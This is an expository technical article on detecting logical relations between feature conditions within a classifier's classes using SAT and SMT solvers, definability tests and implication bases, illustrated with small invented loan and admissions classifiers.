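# Finding Hidden Logical Relations Between a Classifier's Feature Conditions with SAT, SMT and Proof Games

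## Classifiers, feature conditions and the logic needed to query them

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a finite number of classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applications into approved and rejected, and a hospital may use one to sort patients by risk. Most classifiers in use today are trained by a learning algorithm, which adjusts a decision tree, a collection of trees or a neural network until its outputs fit past examples. People choose which facts about an applicant the classifier receives and which classes it can return, but they do not usually choose how those facts will be related among approved applicants. Such relations can arise anyway, because the classifier accepts some combinations of facts and rejects others. For example, every approved applicant without a job may have a guarantor, even though the bank's policy does not require this.

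Logic can express a relation between a classifier's feature conditions exactly, and automated solvers can prove that it holds for every possible input or find an input that violates it. Researchers developed most of these methods for related purposes, mainly to explain individual classifier decisions and to verify digital circuits.

A relation between features can appear in a classifier without anyone putting it there. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) construct a classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: prior work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam, and a grade average (GPA) that meets the university's expectation. It is a naive Bayes classifier, so it starts from a prior probability of admission, here 0.30, and treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence that raises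 or lowers it. An applicant gets in if the result reaches 0.50. Nothing in this specification links work experience to grades. But the paper's table of decisions for all 16 possible applicants shows that six get in, and each of the six has work experience, the expected GPA or both. Lacking work experience multiplies the odds of admission by about 0.044 and lacking the expected GPA multiplies them by about 0.034, while the other two features can multiply them by at most 3.5 and 2.7. An applicant who lacks both work experience and the expected GPA therefore never gets above a probability of 0.006.

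### A constructed loan classifier

The next classifier is an invented one, small enough to check by hand. It decides on loans and has four yes/no features: whether the applicant is employed (E), has a guarantor (G), is a home owner (O) and is over 60 (A). If the applicant is employed, the classifier approves exactly when there is no guarantor. If the applicant is not employed, it approves exactly when there is a guarantor and the applicant owns a home. It ignores age. Four yes/no features give 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, and the classifier approves these six:

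| Approved input | Employed (E) | Guarantor (G) | Home owner (O) | Over 60 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Across all 16 inputs, the features are independent of each other. For any two features, each of the four yes/no combinations occurs in exactly four inputs, so the value of one gives no information about the other. Among the six approved inputs, some of this independence is lost. For example, "employed" holds exactly when "has a guarantor" does not. This relation comes from the two branches of the rule together, not from either one alone, and appears only once the class is fixed.

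With four yes/no features, a table of all possible inputs is enough to answer every question of this sort. Thirty such features already give more than a billion inputs, and a trained model may have hundreds of features, many of them numeric. All but very small classifiers therefore require logical formulas instead of a table.

### Conditions and class formulas

A feature is an input to a classifier, and a feature value is a value it can take. For a yes/no feature, a literal is the statement that the feature holds or that it does not. For example, E means "employed" and ¬E means "not employed". A feature condition is any Boolean combination of statements that a feature has a given value. Literals form feature conditions when joined by ∧ ("and") or ∨ ("or"). If O means "home owner", then E ∧ ¬O ("employed and not a home owner") is a feature condition, and so is the single literal E.

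A class formula is a condition of a special kind: it is true of exactly the inputs that the classifier puts in a given class. For approval in the loan example it is

(E ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬E ∧ G ∧ O),

and for rejection it is the negation of this. The age feature does not occur in it. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, takes class formulas as the definition of a classifier. On that definition a classifier is simply a set of formulas, one for each class, such that no input satisfies two of them and every input satisfies one.

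A neural network or a probabilistic model contains no logical formulas, but a formula can still represent its input-output behavior, which is all that matters here. The admissions classifier computes probabilities, yet it maps each of its 16 inputs to a yes or a no. Shih and colleagues call this map the classifier's decision function, and it does not depend on how the classifier computes its answers. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, point out that when inputs and outputs are all binary, the map is a Boolean function, which a propositional formula can always express. Writing that formula at a manageable size is harder, and whether anyone can do so depends on the type of model.

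Numeric features must also be divided into intervals. Darwiche gives the example of a decision tree that compares a patient's age only with 18 and 40, and body mass index only with 25, 27 and 30. Patients in the same age and index intervals always get the same answer, so the twelve combinations of three age intervals and four index intervals cover infinitely many possible patients. "Age is at least 40" can then be treated like any other statement about a feature value.

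The whole input space consists of every combination of feature values that the encoding allows, whether or not anyone has observed it. It can include impossible inputs, such as Liu and Lorini's example of one that is both male and pregnant. They allow a model of the classifier to leave such inputs out. A background constraint excludes them with a formula, here ¬(male ∧ pregnant), which goes into every query alongside the class formula. The loan example has no background constraint, so all 16 of its inputs count as possible.

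### What a solver returns

In logic, a model of a formula is an input that makes the formula true, which is unrelated to a machine learning model. A formula is satisfiable if it has at least one model and unsatisfiable if it has none. One formula entails another if every model of the first is also a model of the second. A counterexample to a claimed entailment is an input that makes the first formula true and the second false, and one is enough to disprove the claim. When the claim is about how conditions relate within a class, such an input is called a witness because it shows that a combination the claim rules out can occur.

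A SAT solver is a program that takes a propositional formula and either returns an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the formula true, or reports that none exists. To test whether one formula entails another, we give the solver the conjunction of the first formula and the negation of the second. Any assignment it returns is a counterexample. For example, to test the claim that every approved loan applicant owns a home, we combine the approval formula with ¬O. The solver returns, say, E true and G, O and A false, which is the first row of the table and refutes the claim. For the weaker claim that every approved applicant is employed or owns a home, we combine the approval formula with ¬E ∧ ¬O. The solver reports that this query is unsatisfiable, which proves the claim for all 16 inputs. The same result would also be a proof if there were 2³⁰⁰ inputs.

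A solver can also return "unsatisfiable" for a trivial reason. If no input reaches a class, its class formula has no models and entails everything, so any relation holds within the class. It is therefore worth first checking whether the class has a member. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls this the classifier decision problem. It is easy for an ordinary decision tree, where each node tests one feature, because it only requires finding a leaf with the right label and tracing the path back to the root. For a random forest, in which many trees vote, he proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

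SAT is also NP-complete, but Marques-Silva reports that modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses (sets of literals joined by "or"). Their answers are exact if they have enough time to finish. If a solver reaches its time limit first, it returns neither "satisfiable" nor "unsatisfiable", and the claim remains undecided.

SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, allows variables that are not just true or false. An SMT solver accepts formulas whose basic statements come from a theory such as integer or real arithmetic, for example "income minus debt is at least 20,000", and any solution it finds can include numbers as well as truth values. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) uses a toy model with two integer inputs that outputs 2 if both integers are zero or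 less and 1 otherwise. The model has infinitely many possible inputs, so it has no truth table, but an SMT solver can still show that no input with a positive first integer gives output 2. If asked for an input that gives output 1 with a first integer of zero or less, the solver can return 0 and 1. For a decision tree, the interval trick often makes plain SAT sufficient, but a neural network adds up weighted inputs, so SMT's support for arithmetic is useful there.

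### Explaining one decision and relating two conditions

Most work that applies solvers to classifiers aims to explain why a particular input got its output. The standard formal explanation is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Let κ be the classifier and v an input with κ(v) = c. A set S of features is sufficient if κ(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on S. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no sufficient proper subset.

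Ignatiev and colleagues give a simple way to find such an explanation with one solver call per feature. The method starts with all the input's values, tries dropping each in turn, and uses the solver to check whether the remaining values still entail the output. The first approved applicant in the loan table is employed, has no guarantor, owns no home and is not over 60. Age and home ownership can be dropped. "No guarantor" must stay, because the classifier rejects employed applicants who have a guarantor. "Employed" must also stay, because the classifier rejects applicants with neither a job nor a guarantor. The explanation is therefore "employed, no guarantor". The fifth applicant's explanation needs three values, "not employed, guarantor, home owner".

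Abductive explanations and relations within a class are entailments in opposite directions. In an abductive explanation, feature values entail the class, as when E ∧ ¬G entails approval. In a relation within a class, the class entails a statement about features, such as that certain conditions occur together or exclude each other whenever the classifier approves. An explanation also applies to one input, and a neighboring input in the table may need a different one, whereas a relation must hold for the whole class.

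The two are still closely related, and for a classifier with two classes, one can sometimes be converted into the other. Liu and Lorini describe a hypothetical lender that accepts an applicant who is employed and is either male or a property owner. Alice is employed, is not male and rents, so the lender rejects her, and "not male, not an owner" is an abductive explanation of the rejection. Because those two values guarantee rejection, no accepted applicant has both. This is a relation between two conditions inside the accepted class, and it shows that the lender requires property ownership only of applicants who are not male.

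Marques-Silva treats the general case of this backward reading. He uses "counterexample" in an unusual sense, to mean a minimal set of feature values that rules out a class. In his dolphin classifier, "no gills" and "many teeth" together rule out the verdict "not a dolphin", so the two values are incompatible among the animals that get that verdict. The query language that Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) present in *ExplAIner* can express something similar. It has a predicate that is true of a partly filled-in input when the classifier rejects every way of completing it. If two values are filled in, the predicate expresses that they are incompatible within the accepted class. However, what these tools produce directly is a list of single feature values that cannot occur together. Showing that two compound conditions are equivalent, or that two conditions are independent within a class,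 takes several such checks or a separate query.

Queries about a whole class already appear in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021). Its nine standard queries include one for the features that are mandatory or forbidden in a class and one for those that are irrelevant to it. The paper's toy classifier recognizes common hollyhocks by four features and accepts five inputs. All five have deciduous foliage, so that feature is mandatory. Only one lacks heart-shaped leaves, and it has large flowers, so any plant in the class without heart-shaped leaves has large flowers. A query that takes features one at a time does not find this relation, because neither feature is mandatory or forbidden.

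Explanations and relations both require a choice of what "every input" ranges over. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give two versions of the definition of an abductive explanation. The first quantifies over the whole input space and requires a logical representation of the model. The second uses the same formula but restricts the quantifier to a recorded sample of inputs and outputs. The second takes much less computation to check, but an explanation that holds on the sample can fail on an input outside it.

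### Origins

Researchers have treated trained classifiers as formulas since at least 2003, when Chan and Darwiche, in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (online since 2012), converted naive Bayes classifiers into decision diagrams, a compact graph form of a logical function, to test whether two classifiers always agree. In 2018, Shih and colleagues built on that conversion to explain single decisions, while Ignatiev and colleagues reached much the same notion of explanation by encoding neural networks as constraints for a solver. The notion therefore has several names, and Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, note that "PI-explanation", "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" all mean the same thing. The solver calls used to compute explanations have long worked on more than toy examples. Ignatiev, Stuckey and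 Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use them on trained tree ensembles and neural networks to find changes to an input that are guaranteed to change the prediction.

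## Choosing the relation to test: equivalence, incompatibility and independence

Two feature conditions p and q have four possible combinations of truth values: both true, only p true, only q true, or both false. The relation between them within a class depends on which of these combinations occur among the inputs that the classifier puts in that class. If D is the class formula, the combination "only p true" occurs exactly when D ∧ p ∧ ¬q is satisfiable.

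### Three relations and their queries

Equivalence within a class rules out the two combinations in which p and q differ. One query covers both of them. It uses p ⊕ q ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of p and q is true. The conditions are equivalent within the class if and only if

D ∧ (p ⊕ q)

is unsatisfiable. Incompatibility within a class rules out only the combination in which both conditions are true, so it holds if and only if

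D ∧ p ∧ q

is unsatisfiable. Logical independence within a class rules out nothing. It holds if and only if all four of the formulas

D ∧ p ∧ q, D ∧ p ∧ ¬q, D ∧ ¬p ∧ q, D ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q

are satisfiable.

Incompatibility is a special case of a standard query on classifiers. Audemard and colleagues' query for forbidden features also accepts a conjunction of several literals, which is forbidden if its frequency in the class is 0. Two literals are incompatible exactly when their conjunction is forbidden.

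The invented loan classifier has four features, which form six pairs. For each pair, the table shows how many approved inputs have each combination of values.

| Pair of features | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, guarantor | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Employed, home owner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Guarantor, home owner | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Employed, over 60 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
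| Guarantor, over 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Home owner, over 60 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Among approved applicants, "employed" is equivalent to "no guarantor". Only an approved applicant with both a job and a guarantor, or with neither, would satisfy the query D ∧ (E ⊕ ¬G), and the table has a zero for each case. "Not employed" is incompatible with "not a home owner". "Has a guarantor" is also incompatible with "not a home owner", because the approved applicants with a guarantor are exactly those without a job. Age is logically independent of each of the other features, because its three rows contain no zeros.

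An incompatibility is also an implication. If p is incompatible with ¬q, then every input in the class that satisfies p also satisfies q. Because "not employed" and "not a home owner" are incompatible, every approved applicant without a job owns a home. An equivalence consists of two such implications, one in each direction.

Equivalence, incompatibility and independence do not cover every case. If a class has at least one member, there are 15 possible patterns of occurring and missing combinations. In one pattern, no combination is missing and the conditions are logically independent. In four, exactly one combination is missing, so p or its negation is incompatible with q or its negation. In six, two combinations are missing. Two of these six make p equivalent to q or to ¬q, and in the other four, one of the conditions has the same truth value throughout the class. In the last four patterns,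 only one combination occurs, so both conditions are constant. A failed test for equivalence therefore does not show that the conditions are independent. For example, "employed" and "home owner" are neither equivalent nor independent among approved applicants.

### Vacuous results

A condition that no input in the class satisfies is incompatible with every other condition within that class. No approved loan applicant is both employed (E) and backed by a guarantor (G), so E ∧ G is incompatible with both "over 60" and "not over 60" within the approved class. These results are correct but don't depend on age.

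To exclude such cases, we must first check that D ∧ p and D ∧ q are both satisfiable, so that each condition is possible within the class. This also shows that the class has a member. If both are satisfiable, an unsatisfiable D ∧ p ∧ q shows a conflict between the two conditions.

Two conditions are vacuously equivalent in a class if both are always true there or both are always false. Darwiche gives a classifier with three classes and three features, X, Y and Z, each with three values. Its second class contains the three inputs with X = x₃ and Z = z₂, one for each value of Y. "X = x₃" and "Z = z₂" are equivalent within this class, but only because each is true of every member. An equivalence between p and q is informative only if p is true of some members of the class and false of others, so D ∧ p and D ∧ ¬p must both be satisfiable. The equivalence then guarantees the same for q. "Employed"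 and "no guarantor" pass this check, since four approved inputs satisfy both and two satisfy neither.

Independence needs no separate check that the class has members and that both conditions vary within it, because its four queries can all succeed only when this is the case. The four combinations are mutually exclusive, so they also require four different inputs. Darwiche's second class has only three inputs, so no two conditions can be logically independent there.

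### Witnesses and proofs

Two conditions are logically independent if an input exists for each of the four combinations of their truth values. Four witnesses therefore prove independence, however large the input space is. For "employed" and "over 60", the approved inputs 2, 1, 6 and 5 in the loan table are enough. Anyone can check the result by running the classifier on those four inputs, without trusting the solver or the class formula.

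Equivalence and incompatibility are claims that certain inputs do not exist, so even a million approved applicants who conform to one of these relations do not prove that it holds. Proving it requires an "unsatisfiable" answer from a solver or some other argument about the whole input space. A single counterexample refutes either relation, but refuting independence requires a proof that one of the four true/false combinations of the two conditions never occurs.

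The difference matters most when the classifier's formula is unavailable. In *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2022) represent partial knowledge of a classifier as a set of classifiers compatible with what the observer knows. A statement is certain for the observer if it holds for every classifier in the set. Suppose an observer knows only the outputs for some inputs, including four approved inputs that cover all four combinations of p and q. Every compatible classifier approves those four inputs, so independence is certain. An incompatibility remains uncertain as long as an untested input satisfies both conditions, because some compatible classifier approves that input.

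### Logical and statistical independence

Two conditions are statistically independent within a class if knowing that one holds does not change the probability of the other. Statistical independence depends on how often each input occurs, while logical independence depends only on which inputs are possible.

In the loan classifier, two conditions can be logically independent but statistically dependent. Suppose that all six approved inputs are equally likely, and compare "home owner" with "employed and over 60". All four combinations of true and false occur, so the conditions are logically independent. But the probability of being employed and over 60 is 1/4 among the four approved home owners and 1/2 among the two approved applicants who do not own a home, so the conditions are statistically dependent.

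Statistical independence does imply logical independence, provided that each condition has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of each combination is then a product of two positive numbers, so all four combinations must occur. Statistical independence is the stronger property, and it can disappear when the population changes. "Employed" and "over 60" are statistically independent if the six approved inputs are equally likely, but not if most approved applicants over 60 have retired. They are logically independent in both populations.

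Logical independence is a weak finding because it can rest on one strange input that would come up once in a million applications. Incompatibility is stronger. If no input in the class has a given combination, that combination will have frequency 0 in every population.

The class must also be the one the classifier assigns. A naive Bayes classifier, such as the admissions example of Shih and colleagues, assumes that features are statistically independent among applicants with the same true class. Among the applicants that classifier admits, however, "no work experience" and "GPA below expectation" are incompatible. The assumption concerns the true class and allows any relation within the predicted class.

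### Conditions that other conditions define

Testing conditions in pairs can miss a relation among three or more. Another invented classifier approves an applicant exactly when an even number of the conditions "employed", "home owner" and "over 60" are true, meaning none or exactly two. Among approved applicants, any two of the conditions take all four combinations of values, so every pair is logically independent. Yet the values of any two determine the third. For example, an approved applicant who is employed and does not own a home must be over 60.

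Logicians call this relation definability. Lang and Marquis (1998), in *Two forms of dependence in propositional logic*, say that a set X of variables defines a variable y with respect to a formula if every assignment of truth values to X, together with the formula, entails y or entails ¬y. They extend the notion from single variables to compound formulas. If the formula is the class formula D, the definition covers relations within a class, so anyone who knows the truth values of X and that the input is in the class can work out y.

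Their example is a circuit with inputs a, b and c. The signal x is true if a or b is true, y is true if b and c differ, and z is true if x and y differ. The inputs define z, but x and z also define y, even though the circuit computes z from y. Definability therefore does not show which value produces which. Similarly, the equivalence of "employed" and "no guarantor" among approved applicants does not mean that having a job prevents anyone from having a guarantor.

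A method that Alessandro Padoa published in 1903 turns definability into a single query. Lagniez, Lonca and Marquis, in *Improving Model Counting by Leveraging Definability*, state it for propositional logic. Take two copies of the formula, let them share the variables in X, and rename all other variables in the second copy. Then require y to be true in the first copy and false in the second. X defines y if and only if the result is unsatisfiable. To test whether "guarantor" defines "employed" among approved applicants, the query is

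D(E, G, O, A) ∧ D(E′, G, O′, A′) ∧ E ∧ ¬E′.

Both copies describe approved applicants with the same value of G. An approved applicant has a guarantor exactly when they have no job, so the copies must also agree on E. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and G defines E. If we ask instead whether E defines O, the solver can return approved inputs 3 and 1. Both applicants are employed but only input 3 owns a home, so E does not define O. A witness against definability is always a pair of inputs that agree on the defining condition and differ on the condition to be defined.

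Equivalence is a special case of definability. If a single condition p defines q within a class, then q is equivalent there to p, equivalent to ¬p, or constant. The constant conditions are the mandatory and forbidden ones, which even the empty set of conditions defines.

Padoa's query shows that a definition exists but does not produce it. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that whenever the values of X determine y, some formula over X is equivalent to y given the original formula. Lagniez and colleagues use the query to detect definitions without searching for them, because the search can be infeasible. There are 2 to the power 2ᵏ logically distinct formulas over k variables, which is more than four billion for k = 5. Their example has five variables, a to e, and entails that d is equivalent to a ∧ (b ∨ c) and e to ¬a ∨ (b ↔ c), where ↔ means "has the same truth value as". Padoa's query detects that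 d and e are both definable, but a program that looks only for equivalent literals or for single "and", "or" and "exclusive or" definitions misses both definitions.

Lagniez and colleagues use the method to simplify formulas before counting their models, and they tested it on 703 benchmark formulas from areas such as planning, circuits and Bayesian networks. Applying it to the class formula of a trained classifier instead requires two precautions. The first concerns the limit on the solver's effort, because their program treats a variable as not defined if the solver reaches that limit. In their work this only misses a possible simplification, but in a study of a classifier it could lead to a false report of independence. The second concerns empty classes, whose formulas are unsatisfiable. Lang and Marquis point out that every set of variables defines every variable with respect to an unsatisfiable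 formula, so they call a definition nontrivial only if the formula has a model.

### Conditions that force a decision

Other relations hold between a condition and the classifier's decision. A condition p forces a class, defined by the formula D, if every input that satisfies p is in the class, that is, if p ∧ ¬D is unsatisfiable. Abductive explanations are forcing conditions, but a forcing condition need not be a list of single feature values. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines a "space explanation" of a class as any logical formula that guarantees the class, and derives such formulas from proofs about neural networks. These formulas can include relations between features, which a list of fixed values cannot express.

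Two conditions can force the same class or different classes. In the loan example, "employed, no guarantor" and "not employed, guarantor, home owner" both force approval, while "employed, guarantor" forces rejection. If two conditions force different classes, no allowed input can satisfy both, because it would then belong to two classes. Here too, an impossible condition vacuously forces every class, so we should check that some allowed input satisfies a condition before reporting that it forces any class.

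### Decision independence and the two-copy test

A classifier's decision is independent of a feature if changing that feature, with all others fixed, never changes the output. The test uses two copies of the model with the same values for every feature except the one in question. For a classifier with two classes and features x₁ to xₙ, the query for feature i is

D(x) ∧ ¬D(x′) ∧ (xⱼ ↔ x′ⱼ for every j other than i).

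If the query is unsatisfiable, the decision is independent of feature i. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions. With more than two classes, the query requires the two outputs to differ.

In the loan example, the query for age is unsatisfiable. For home ownership, the solver returns two applicants who are not employed and have a guarantor. One owns a home and the other doesn't, and the classifier approves only the home owner. Home ownership makes no difference for employed applicants, but one such pair refutes decision independence.

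Finding a feature in the formula doesn't show that the decision depends on it. For example, (E ∧ A) ∨ (E ∧ ¬A) contains the age condition A but is equivalent to E. Likewise, a neural network can give a feature a nonzero weight that is too small to change any decision.

Audemard and colleagues call a feature irrelevant to a class if changing it never takes an input out of that class, and they recommend the query for detecting bias, where a decision depends on a feature it should not depend on. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) instead calls a feature irrelevant for a given input if it occurs in none of that input's abductive explanations. Its example classifier returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, features 1 and 4 are both 1, or features 3 and 4 are both 1, and otherwise returns 0. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0), feature 2 is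 irrelevant because the values of features 1 and 3 alone guarantee the output 0, as do those of features 1 and 4. But for (1, 1, 0, 0), changing feature 2 changes the output from 1 to 0. Irrelevance for one input is therefore no evidence of decision independence.

Liu and Lorini generalize decision independence from one feature to any set of features. They call a classifier X-definite, for a set X of features, if any two inputs that agree on X get the same output. Decision independence of feature i is the case where X contains all the other features. Their hypothetical lender records whether an applicant lives in the city center, but its classifier is definite with respect to sex, employment and property ownership, so the address never affects the output. An X-definite classifier is also definite with respect to every set that contains X, and any classifier with finitely many features is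 definite with respect to the set of all of them.

Their logic expresses this with an operator [X]. The formula [X]φ is true at an input if φ is true at every input that agrees with it on X, so [∅]φ means that φ is true everywhere. The statement that the truth value of q depends only on X then becomes

[∅]((q → [X]q) ∧ (¬q → [X]¬q)),

where → means "implies". A classifier is X-definite if this holds with q replaced by "the output is c", for each class c. Decision independence is therefore definability applied to the output: the remaining features define the class. The same operator can express definability within a class c, if t(c) stands for "the output is c":

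[∅]((t(c) ∧ q) → [X](t(c) → q)).

If t(c) is "approved", q is "employed" and X contains only "guarantor", this means that if one approved applicant is employed, so is every approved applicant with the same guarantor status. The loan classifier satisfies this condition, but it is not definite with respect to the guarantor feature, because it approves some applicants without a guarantor and rejects others.

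### Where the two families disagree

"Employed" and "no guarantor" are equivalent among approved applicants, but neither guarantees approval, because the classifier rejects every applicant who satisfies only one of them. The equivalence also does not make either feature redundant, because an approved, employed applicant who acquired a guarantor would be rejected. A bank would need the two-copy test to determine whether it could drop a question from its application form.

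Conditions that force the same class can be related in different ways within that class. The loan classifier's two approval rules are incompatible because one requires having a job and the other requires not having one. Huang and colleagues give another example, a classifier that returns 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1 and does not use its fourth. "Features 1 and 2 are both 1" and "features 1 and 3 are both 1" each force the output 1. Within that class, the two conditions are logically independent because an input can satisfy both, either one alone, or neither (if only features 2 and 3 are 1).

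Two features can be logically independent within a class even when the classifier's decision depends on both. The hollyhock classifier of Audemard and colleagues accepts plants with all four combinations of "large flowers" and "light green stem", so these features are logically independent within the class. But the one accepted plant without heart-shaped leaves has both features, and changing either leads to rejection. In the even-number classifier, all features are pairwise logically independent among approved applicants, yet changing any one of them always reverses the decision. Logical independence within a class therefore cannot show that a classifier ignores a protected feature such as age.

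Decision independence implies logical independence if there is no background constraint. Suppose the decision is independent of age, and let q be a condition on other features that is true of some approved applicants and false of others. If we take one approved applicant of each kind and change whether each is over 60, the classifier still approves both, so all four combinations of "over 60" and q occur among approved applicants. This argument can fail under a background constraint, because a changed applicant may be impossible. For example, if a constraint excludes employed people over 60, the loan decision is still independent of age, but "employed" and "over 60" become incompatible among approved applicants.

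Constraints can also make the two-copy test vacuous. Suppose a classifier has separate features for "retired" and "over 60" and rejects exactly the retired applicants, and the background constraint allows only inputs in which the two features agree. No two allowed inputs differ in just one of these features, so both one-feature queries are unsatisfiable, and the decision appears to be independent of retirement and of age, although together they determine it. Letting both features change in the same query fixes this. Liu and Lorini's definition of a biased decision does so by comparing inputs that may differ in any number of protected features. Without a constraint, testing one feature at a time is enough, because any larger change can be broken into single-feature changes, and if none of these alters the output, the whole change doesn't either.

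## Testing relations on a finite sample of inputs

The simplest test of a relation requires only the ability to run the classifier, not access to its weights, trees or class formula. The tester runs the classifier on a sample of inputs, taken from past records or a random generator, and keeps the inputs that the classifier puts in the class of interest. Each kept input becomes a row in a table and each feature condition a column, with a 1 where the input satisfies the condition and a 0 where it doesn't. On this sample, two conditions are equivalent if their columns match, incompatible if no row has a 1 in both columns, and logically independent if the rows contain all four combinations of 0 and 1.

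Suppose a sample for the invented loan classifier includes four of the six approved inputs:

| Approved input | Employed (E) | Guarantor (G) | Home owner (O) | Over 60 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The columns for E and G differ in every row, so "employed" is equivalent to "no guarantor" on the sample, as it is in the whole class. The columns for G and A never both contain a 1 in the same row, so "has a guarantor" and "over 60" are incompatible on the sample. This second relation is false in the whole class, because approved input 6 has a guarantor and is over 60. It holds on the sample only because input 6 is missing, and the four rows alone cannot show which of the two relations is true of the whole class.

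A single witness in the sample, by contrast, can disprove a relation such as equivalence. Input 1 is an approved applicant who is employed and does not own a home, so "employed" and "home owner" are not equivalent among approved applicants. This result holds for the whole input space if the classifier is deterministic and the input satisfies the background constraint, which randomly generated inputs may violate. A sample can also supply the four witnesses that prove logical independence.

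Sampling is useful before running a solver. It quickly eliminates relations that have common counterexamples, so the solver only has to check the rest.

### Implication bases

Comparing columns in pairs misses implications with several conditions on the left, and listing all of those produces a lot of repetition. Formal concept analysis, the mathematical study of tables of objects and their attributes, has a standard remedy. An implication X → Y between attribute sets holds in a table if every row with all the attributes in X also has all those in Y. The four-row loan table satisfies twelve implications whose right-hand side is a single attribute not already on the left. Many are redundant. For example, "guarantor and over 60 implies home owner" follows from "guarantor implies home owner".

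An implication base is a set of implications from which one can derive every implication that holds in the table and no others. The derivations use Armstrong's axioms: a set of attributes implies each of its subsets, adding the same attributes to both sides preserves an implication, and implications can be chained. The Duquenne-Guigues basis is the smallest implication base. In *Average Size of Implicational Bases*, Kahn and Bazin (2018) define it as the set of implications P → P″, one for each pseudo-intent P. The closure P″ of an attribute set P contains every attribute shared by all rows that have every attribute in P, or all attributes if there are no such rows. A set P is a pseudo-intent if it differs from its closure and contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-intent inside it.

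In the loan sample, only input 5 has a guarantor, and it also owns a home, so {G} has the closure {G, O} and is a pseudo-intent. Only input 4 is over 60, so {A} has the closure {E, O, A} and is another. {E} and {O} equal their own closures. {E, G} does not, but it contains the pseudo-intent {G} without containing O, so it fails the second requirement. {E, G, O} passes both, and no row has all three attributes. There are no other pseudo-intents, which leaves three implications in place of twelve:

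G → O

A → E ∧ O

E ∧ G ∧ O → A

The last implication holds vacuously, since its left-hand side never occurs. Together with the first, it means that "employed" and "has a guarantor" are incompatible. The second implication is true of the sample but false of the class. Either of the two missing inputs would refute part of it, since input 2 is over 60 but does not own a home, and input 6 is over 60 but has no job.

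This table has no attribute for "not employed", so its basis cannot express that every approved applicant without a job has a guarantor. To include such relations, the tester adds a column for the negation of each feature. With these eight columns and all six approved inputs, the basis contains eight implications. Three only rule out rows in which a feature is both true and false. The other five are

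E → ¬G

¬G → E

¬E → G ∧ O

G → ¬E ∧ O

¬O → E ∧ ¬G

and every implication between literals in the approved class follows from them. Age has disappeared from the list, as it should. Using the basis in this way carries it over from data analysis to the study of a classifier. The columns can also represent compound conditions, which the tester must choose in advance.

To compute the basis, a program goes through sets of attributes in an order that puts every set after its subsets, and adds an implication whenever it reaches a pseudo-intent. *LinCbO* (2020), which presents a fast algorithm, describes NextClosure as the most common method. Kahn and Bazin note that even this smallest basis can be exponentially large relative to the table, but they prove that its average size in one model of random tables is at most quasi-polynomial, which is much smaller than exponential. Even a short basis can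 be hard to compute. *Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (Babin, 2026) proves that unless P = NP, no algorithm can always produce the basis in time polynomial in the combined size of the table and the basis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the main proof. For wide tables, testing only implications with one or two literals on the left is therefore more practical.

The list of implications describes only the rows in the table, regardless of how the tester obtains the list. In attribute exploration, an interactive extension of the method, the tester asks an expert for a counterexample to each implication before accepting it.

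### What a sample without counterexamples supports

A relation that survives the sample may still be false, but a large sample limits how often it can fail. Let θ be its violation rate, the probability that a randomly drawn approved input violates it. If the draws are independent, the probability that n approved inputs all conform is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on θ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For 300 inputs,

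(1 − θ)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994,

or just under 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of 300 without a single violation would turn up less than once in 20 attempts.

The calculation assumes that the tester chose the relation before looking at the sample and drew the inputs independently from one fixed distribution. Applications from the same household would not be independent. The figure of 300 counts only approved inputs. If the classifier approves one applicant in five, the tester needs about 1,500 applicants to get that many.

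The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the inputs. A relation that rarely fails among last year's applicants may fail often among next year's, or among inputs drawn uniformly from all combinations of feature values. A low violation rate can also leave many counterexamples. Suppose a classifier with 20 yes/no features approves half of its 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the tester samples uniformly. A violation rate of 0.99% among approved inputs would then mean about 5,200 counterexamples.

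Testing many relations on the same sample requires a larger sample than testing one. With 20 yes/no features, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each pair has four possible incompatibilities, because each feature can be true or false, which makes 760 in total. A false incompatibility with a violation rate of 1% has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of showing no violation in 300 draws. If there were 100 such incompatibilities, about five would pass the test by chance, and a tester who reported only those that passed would have no warning that some were false.

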